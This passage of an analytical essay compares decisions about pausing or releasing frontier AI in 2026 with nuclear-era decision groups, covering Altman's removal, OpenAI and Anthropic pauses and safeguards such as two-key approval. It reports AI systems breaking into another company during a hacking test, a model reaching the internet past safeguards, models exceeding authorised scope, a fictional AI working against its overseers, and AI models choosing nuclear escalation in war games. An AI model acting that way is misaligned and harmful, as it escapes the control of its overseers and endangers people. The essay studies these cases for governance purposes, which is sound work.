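The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally" binding, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, and suggested that a committee might oversee the industry, without saying who would sit on it or whether companies would have to follow its decisions. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. OpenAI already had a board committee that oversaw safety, so at least that part of the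 accord required little change.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other members: Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton is a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission with no background in AI research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

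The force advises and coordinates. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due about the start of February 2027 if the count began with Trump's announcement. The force will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents and recommend better federal responses under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so he seems unlikely to recommend a pause.

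The Justice Department then announced its own task force on 5 November. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. Investigating and prosecuting misuse is a different job from deciding whether a company may train a model.

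The government had used much stronger powers in June, before any of these bodies existed. Anthropic suspended two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials then decided OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan writes that the government restricted and released models with few rules and little transparency, and she does not name the officials. The government can therefore stop a release without any law written for AI, companies cannot easily predict when it will do so, and the public cannot tell who decided.

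### The channel with China

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for the US and Chinese governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it an "incident reporting hotline" and welcomes it. The channel is for exchanging information and gives neither country a say in which AI models the other trains.

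The administration does not seem to want more than that. Earlier in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 29 September, four days after the channel was announced, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, Cybernews reported.

### The episodes

The table sets out seven decisions. It covers security incidents only where they led to one.

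| Episode | Who decided | What they knew | Who could object | How long it held | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes Altman, November 2023 | Four of six directors | Their own complaints about his candour, without a full inquiry | Nobody beforehand; staff and investors afterwards | Five days | Public statements and a later review for OpenAI |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Probably the board, on a proposal from Amodei | That a pause could cost it ground to rivals | The trust, if the board consulted it | Anthropic delayed training in November without the pledge | Self-reported, with press accounts |
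| Anthropic suspends Fable 5, June 2026 | Trump administration officials, number unknown | That the model had capabilities they thought dangerous | Anthropic, though it had to comply | Several weeks | Press account that names no officials |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | OpenAI's leadership, number unknown | That its own AI agents had broken into another company | Safety Advisory Group and board committee | About two weeks, longer for the largest run | Self-reported |
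| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI's leadership, number unknown | That a model had got onto the internet without permission | Safety Advisory Group and board committee | Apparently over by 30 November | Self-reported |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's leadership, number unknown | That the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Safety Advisory Group and board committee | Still in force on 18 November | Wall Street Journal report; OpenAI later confirmed it had held the model back |
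| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | Amodei announced it; number unknown | No incident, he says; he wanted stronger safeguards first | Board and trust | Until January at least | Self-reported |

In most of these cases, outsiders do not know how many people made the decision or what they said to one another. The entries under "who could object" mostly list formal rights, and there is little evidence that anyone used them.

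Anthropic's two decisions seem inconsistent. In February it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and according to Semafor it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced that it had slowed down on its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, until at least January.

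UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues during the pause, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time. Still, he argued that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month gap. The company gave up a promise to pause and then slowed down anyway, so its promises have been a poor guide to its behaviour. Its behaviour seems to have depended more on what Amodei and his colleagues wanted at the time.

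### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, whom the four removed as chairman the same day. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

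The four OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 had clear legal authority to do so. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit, so they did not need investors' consent. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

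Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The employees may have been loyal to Altman or angry at the lack of an explanation, but they also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. On the night of 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

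A law firm later reviewed the affair for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the directors had acted within their discretion but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development had not motivated them. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board dismissed a chief executive to stop a dangerous model. Employees might side with directors who identified a specific danger and explained it.

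But it is good evidence that a board's legal power is not enough. The directors' decision depended on staff continuing to work under a new chief executive, and the staff refused. Secrecy made this worse, because the four told almost nobody in advance, which kept Altman from organising against them beforehand but left them without allies when he did. Anthropic's trust would face a similar problem if its directors dismissed Amodei, since the founders who stayed would still control the special share and many employees would probably side with him.

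### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

By contrast, OpenAI's own leaders chose to slow down in the late summer of 2026. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

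On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful public model. The August pause may have made that release safer, but it did not delay it by much.

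*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework* because Astra had come close to the Critical level for hacking. Several outside experts had told Fortune that the breach may have crossed that level. OpenAI had promised to pause development at the Critical level until it had better controls, so the leaders who had to decide whether the old rule required a pause were also writing its replacement. They may have had good reasons to rewrite it, because the old framework was vague about what to do at the Critical level. But when the same people apply a rule and revise it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are following it.

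OpenAI appears to have given up more in its September decisions. After a model got around safeguards and reached the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. A company that only wanted to look careful could have done so without withholding a finished product from its customers. OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards.

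It is unclear who argued for the September pause. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote publicly that no developer had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He could have reached Altman without a blog post, so he was probably also writing for people outside the company. The pause followed within three weeks, but OpenAI attributed it to an incident that also occurred in that time. No public evidence shows whether the warning, the incident or both led to the pause.

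OpenAI also decided when each pause would end. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would at least leave a record for others to check later. The company was still writing the framework, and it described full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal.

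### The employee letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

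Unlike Szilard's 1945 petition, the letter was public from the start and did not depend on officials to pass it on. Most of the signatories had no formal say in what their employers trained or released, so they were putting pressure on the decision group from outside. But Amodei and several of his co-founders also signed, as did Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter was therefore partly a request from decision-makers for the government to make it easier for them to choose differently.

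The signatories argued that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer may be safer if all of them slow down, but any that slows down alone loses ground. The argument has some force, and governments face the same problem, as Bessent's remark about China shows. But it is not quite true, because within months of the letter OpenAI and then Anthropic did slow down alone for weeks at a time. Slowing down alone for a year would be much harder.

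The letter was also a mild form of dissent that had few consequences for its signatories. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and resigned in September, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, publicly agreed with him about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and kept his job. That suggests Anthropic tolerates open disagreement. It is less clear whether the disagreement changes anything. Johnson's White House also tolerated dissent, but colleagues would hear an adviser out and then ignore him.

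### Who the companies think should decide

When he announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November, Amodei also asked Congress to take some of these decisions away from companies like his. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he wants the government to be able to halt development temporarily, and he wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to help train the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, but he argues that only a law would bind the whole industry.

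Hours later Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems should exceed human abilities, and wrote that society should decide where to set them. They left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because the company produced them with internal code. A regulator would need a developer's help to use such figures to decide when that developer had to stop.

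There is reason to doubt how much outside control the companies want. Alex Bores, a member of the New York legislature, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states while its leaders publicly warned about the dangers of AI. This is a critic's allegation, but lobbying records make it easier to check than anyone's motives. Democrats won heavily in the November elections, which made a federal law more likely. If Congress considers one, the companies' lobbying on audits and on the power to halt training will be better evidence of what they want than their essays.

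## Where the nuclear precedent fits AI and where it fails

Several AI executives describe their work in nuclear terms. According to Minval Politika's Russian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has compared himself to Szilard. Altman often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, when people ask how governments could regulate AI. The comparison to Szilard is odd for a chief executive, because Amodei helps decide when his company trains its next model, whereas Szilard could not get his petition to Truman in 1945.

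### What writers have taken from the nuclear record

In 2013 MIRI asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, how well policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They looked for six features:

- the threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time;
- the world has very little experience of it;
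- a good outcome needs difficult global coordination;
- preparing properly takes careful work long in advance;
- policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem;
- failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Sinick thought the missile crisis counted against elites even if the chance of all-out nuclear war was only 1%, because the people in charge had every reason to avoid it and still made many poor decisions. That is reasonable, but it treats elites as interchangeable. On 27 October Kennedy wanted a trade that most of his advisers opposed. How well elites do therefore depends partly on who has the final say, and none of the six features covers that.

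*A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, by the essayist Gwern, is more pessimistic. It tells the story of the early atomic bomb as if it were about a future technology. A scientist, later revealed to be the mathematician John von Neumann, urges his government to give its rival an ultimatum: accept inspections or be destroyed. The politicians have years of warning and proof of the danger, but they do nothing meaningful, and the rival builds the weapon in half the time the experts expected. Some readers replied that doing nothing was better than von Neumann's plan, which would have required the United States to keep inspecting every possible bomb factory in the world forever and to destroy anyone who refused. Gwern answered that surviving the Cold War does not prove it was safe. He is right, but that doesn't make the ultimatum any safer.

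Gwern also exaggerates the inaction. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, describe the years after 1944 as a rare period in which great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. According to one study in the review, it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If so, the problem was more that politicians made an offer their rival would not accept than that they ignored the danger.

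Writers on AI disagree with some nuclear planners about secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concluded that a leading AI developer should not put off safety research until just before it builds a dangerous system, because its ideas would leak and its rivals would be close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires. The May 1945 meeting on surrender terms supports them, because Stimson could not mention the bomb there. But six days of secrecy in October 1962 gave Kennedy time to change his mind. Secrecy seems to do more harm when it separates people who need to talk to one another than when it briefly hides their discussion from a rival.

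Hatz sorts the 43 works in the review into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. None is devoted to the decision group itself, meaning who belongs to it, how its members argue and who can overrule them.

Hatz's main finding is that the differences between nuclear weapons and AI weaken the comparison less than critics think. Researchers mostly use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to warn about policies that failed, or to get ambitious proposals considered. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be alike. A claim that AI executives will decide as presidents did does require a resemblance, but between the people and their meetings rather than the technologies. Some standard objections, such as that inspectors can track nuclear material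 but not algorithms, therefore have little bearing on that claim.

### What carries over

Companies can keep a model's abilities secret, much as governments hid the bomb, and executives can then decide what to do without hearing from people who would object. But AI researchers usually know what they are building, while most workers at the plants that made material for the first atomic bombs did not, so they could not object. More than a thousand AI workers signed a public letter about the danger in July 2026.

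Research on how groups reach decisions applies about as well to AI as to nuclear weapons, since most of the experiments involved neither. It may even be easier to apply to AI, because executives deciding whether to release a model usually have weeks to form subgroups or hold a second-chance meeting, while a president answering a missile warning has no time for either.

A chief executive who can overrule his safety advisers resembles a president with sole authority. But a president, unlike a chief executive, cannot be dismissed by a board over a weekend or reinstated because his staff threaten to leave. Founders may also matter more than presidents, because in Mukunda's theory the leaders who make the most difference are those who skipped the usual years of filtering, and a founder gets the top job by creating the company. Evidence from American presidents gives the theory only modest support,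 though, and technology executives are very different from presidents.

The comparison is weakest for subordinates. Manhattan Project scientists had little influence over how the bomb was used, although *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites the project as a lesson that scientists have considerable influence. AI researchers probably have more, because rival companies want to hire them and their employers can't easily replace them.

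But some of the subordinates are now AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers of racing to build AI: falling behind a rival, provoking a war, and losing control to systems far more intelligent than people. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new. An AI system might influence the people deciding whether to keep using it, whereas Savitsky's torpedo could not influence his decision about whether to fire it. Handing more work to AI systems also leaves fewer people in Petrov's position.

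Public pressure reaches AI companies differently, because executives have to worry first about investors, customers and staff, while Kennedy worried about voters and Congress. It may also push in a different direction. In 1962 Kennedy expected the public to punish him for doing too little, which pushed him towards force, but people who fear AI would mostly want a company to stop. The finding that domestic politics made the missile crisis more dangerous is therefore a poor reason to keep the public out of decisions about AI.

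### Differences between the two domains

Unlike Truman and Kennedy, AI executives and their staff stand to gain a great deal of money by continuing AI development, which gives them a reason to believe that continuing is safe. Companies do not always follow this incentive, since OpenAI shelved a finished model in September 2026. But the 2008 financial crisis may be a better precedent for the effect of financial incentives than any nuclear confrontation. MIRI notes that some of the people whose decisions helped cause the crisis received large bonuses, and that officials ignored warnings about unlikely disasters or assumed that preventing them was somebody else's job.

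Having several rival developers weakens the precedent more seriously. Suppose five of them each face the same dangerous choice, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%

If one company improves its deliberations until its own chance is only 1%, the total falls to just 35%:

1 − 0.99 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.35

Either Kennedy or Khrushchev could have started a war, and the danger grows with each additional group that can make such a choice. Competition can also undermine precautions. In a model of technology races that Hatz reviews, investing in safety sometimes raised the overall risk because it encouraged developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous in that model.

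Unlike a nuclear launch, AI has no single moment of decision, but the choices that built the nuclear arsenals often had none either. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb was two or three smaller decisions, and the bombing of Nagasaki needed no further decision in Washington after Hiroshima. A company that trains a slightly stronger model every few months is in a similar position, so in this respect the early nuclear record is more relevant than the Cuban missile crisis.

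After Hiroshima nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but experts still disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control. Rendall and colleagues point out that even measurements of what current systems can do are imprecise. The closest nuclear parallel is the question of whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere, because nobody had seen that happen either. Physicists could answer that question with known laws and deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but AI developers have no comparable calculation. Anthropic has written that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible". According to the essay that Minval Politika summarises, recent incidents, in which models got out of their test environments, have done too little visible harm to create lasting political pressure.

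Harm from AI may also stay hidden. Radar would have shown within minutes whether Petrov's alarm was real, but a suspicion that a model is deceiving its developers might never be settled, since a model that hides its aims well looks just like an honest one. This makes it harder to learn from close calls, because nobody knows how many there have been, and it makes a long period without disaster weaker evidence of safety than it would be for nuclear weapons.

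AI changes faster than nuclear weapons did. The United States first discussed a hydrogen bomb in 1942 and tested one ten years later. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, little more than a year after publishing them. Hatz suggests that the most relevant historical comparison might change faster than researchers can study it. But fast technical progress does not force anyone to decide within minutes. If executives feel they must decide this week, the pressure usually comes from competitors.

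### A committee that votes six to four

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, is one of the few detailed accounts of a decision group facing a dangerous AI system. In 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research. Its safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, somebody leaks their memo to the press, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

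The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that adds safety training and monitoring but lets the company proceed at almost full speed. In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and by 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers find the proof they need to shut Agent-4 down.

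Two of the ten members would have to switch to turn the first vote into the second. One switch would produce a 5–5 tie, and what happened next would depend on whether the committee needed a majority to continue or a majority to stop. That rule can matter as much as a member's opinion. Suppose each of the ten independently has a 60% chance of voting to continue:

| Rule | Chance that the company keeps using the model |
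|---|---|
| Stopping needs six votes, so a tie means continuing | 83% |
| Continuing needs six votes, so a tie means stopping | 63% |
| Continuing needs seven votes | 38% |

Changing the rule lowers the chance of continuing from 83% to 38% without changing anyone's mind. A strict rule would also stop more safe systems, so it makes sense only if wrongly continuing is much worse than wrongly stopping.

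The story makes the vote look more decisive than a real one would probably be. In the story, Agent-4 really is dangerous, which readers know but the committee does not. Somebody also catches the deception, although Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would. The vote is binding, whereas ExComm's opinions never bound Kennedy. And slowing down works only because several dozen outside experts join the project, the president merges the leading American developers' computing resources, and researchers find a way to make a safe successor within months.

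Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the disastrous ending first and added the other later to show a more hopeful outcome, so comparing the two does not estimate how much a vote would change. The comparison also does not separate the influence of individuals from that of political culture, because the committee slows down partly out of its members' own fears and partly because of immense public pressure.

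### An AI adviser in the room

One exercise offers a little evidence about how a real group would use advice from AI. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) presented technology and regional experts with an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan and an AI assistant that suggested military options. The exercise tested AI advice in a military crisis, so it has little bearing on how a group would decide whether to halt a dangerous model.

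The assistant seemed likely to slow the discussion. The experts wanted to know how it worked and why it had made each recommendation, and to compare its advice with that of the people at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh think such a system could weaken groupthink by suggesting options nobody had considered, but could also worsen it because members might hesitate to challenge an adviser they believed knew everything. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The department that built the system would probably gain influence, and the Defense Department can afford to build more than the State Department.

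A group can also lose the benefit of having several members if they all trust the same AI system. If they all consult it before a meeting, they may share its mistakes even if none of them is trying to please the leader.

It is uncertain how bad those mistakes could be. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which three AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

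| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. None of the models chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

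*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's games. In Payne's paper, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising an alert. The paper also says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in almost all the games, so a figure near 95% may also be right if it counts games in which at least one side used them. The percentages in the table imply that 32 of the 42 players used them.

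League and Dawson ran their own crisis game between two nuclear powers and got a very different result. The AI players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals a game sets matter more than the models' dispositions. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame the models' training text, which covers threatening and fighting much more than backing down. League and Dawson accept that they cannot tell which explanation is right, because they had only a few runs of each version and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

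The long list of violent options that Payne's models saw every turn could by itself have influenced their choices, since American survey respondents became more willing to choose a limited nuclear strike after first seeing a much deadlier one. The models were also playing leaders rather than advising them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The results are still a reason for caution, because the officials in Pauly's war games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne also cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which AI models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same US–China crisis.

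An AI adviser could do harm without recommending a nuclear strike. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, suggests that AI support may bias nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts expected AI to slow decisions down, but those experts had time to question it. A president with ten minutes to decide would not have that time and might simply do what the system recommended.

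### Safeguards that might carry over

Groves held Szilard's petition until it was too late, which suggests that dissenters need a way to bypass the people they disagree with. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes one for a future AI project run by the US government. Technical staff could raise a safety concern through a representative, who would keep their names secret, and the project would have to resolve the concern, not just record it. In a team of ten specialists, though, colleagues might easily guess who had complained.

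Setting thresholds in advance means deciding which test results would stop the work before anyone has a finished model to lose. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to report dangerous abilities well before they reach the level that would trigger a pause, so that leaders have time to react. Kennedy's experience shows the danger of thresholds that commit a leader to escalate. His September promise not to accept missiles in Cuba helped trap him in a confrontation. He had also agreed in advance to retaliate if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but when they did, he wisely held back. A commitment to stop is much safer than a commitment to attack, because a leader who stops by mistake can usually start again. But AI companies can rewrite their own thresholds, so somebody else needs to hold them to the original ones.

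Outside evaluators need the independence that Kennedy's CIA advisers lacked before the Bay of Pigs and the knowledge that Stimson's physicists lacked in 1945. If a company paid its evaluators and showed them only the test results it selected, they would have neither. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that one team estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage and that different people be responsible for reducing it. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the outside researchers find the proof.

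With two-key approval, a company could train or release a model only if two people or bodies agreed. The second key adds little if its holder works for the first or sees only the same evidence. It also has a cost. If two independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of safe models, together they will block

1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19%

Going ahead should therefore require two separate approvals, but one person should be able to call a stop in an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse would let either technical staff or leaders trigger a pause, and would have Congress give a board of technical experts binding power over whether to train new models. A code lock like those on nuclear weapons would help less, because once a company has released a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and the release can't be undone.

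Direct lines between rivals might be more useful for AI than they were for missiles. Chivvis and Kavanagh describe an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for the accidental killing of Americans if the adversary's weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved. A government whose AI system had malfunctioned would need to explain that quickly and convincingly. The new US–China channel could carry the explanation, but the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it. Sharing technical safety methods is harder. In a study that Hatz reviews, Jeffrey Ding found that cooperation on complex nuclear safety technology required a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

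Warnings also have to travel quickly inside a government. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the United States set up a system for urgent intelligence in 1959 that, within a year, cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. But a fast channel only helps if somebody decides to send the message. In 1962, Strategic Air Command took an hour and a half to tell McNamara that a U-2 had strayed over the Soviet Union.

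### Few hands or many

The best argument for leaving decisions about AI to a small group is that everyone knows whom to blame. In 2008 responsibility was spread so widely that many officials could assume the risk belonged to somebody else. A small group can also act quickly, keep dangerous technical details secret and make concessions that a larger group would leak. Kennedy could promise to remove the Jupiter missiles partly because he discussed the offer with so few people.

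The small groups that made nuclear decisions were seldom accountable in practice, since they often kept those decisions secret for months or years. People can hold a group to account only if they learn of its decisions in time to respond. An AI company that wants to keep control of its decisions should therefore at least publish them promptly, along with its reasons and any internal objections.

Spreading the decision can mean two opposite things. Today it mostly means that several companies can each go ahead without the others' permission, which in the earlier example gave a 41% chance that somebody would do so wrongly. It could instead mean that nobody may go ahead until several independent bodies agree. If all five had to approve, and each still had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, the chance that it got through would be

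0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

Real reviewers would share some blind spots, so the true figure would be much higher. They would also obstruct useful work. If each approved 90% of safe models, all five would approve only 59% of them. That obstruction seems justified for a system that might escape control, but not for an ordinary product update.

Requiring everyone's agreement still means giving some authority power over all the developers, and that authority could misuse it. Kokotajlo and colleagues address this risk in their hopeful ending, where some of the people in charge of the merged American project fantasise about using the AI to take over the world. The committee therefore lets every member read every other member's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can plot with its help. That is a sensible rule against a coup, but under a similar rule in October 1962, Taylor, Nitze and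 Johnson would have learned of Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiters, and he might not have dared to make it.
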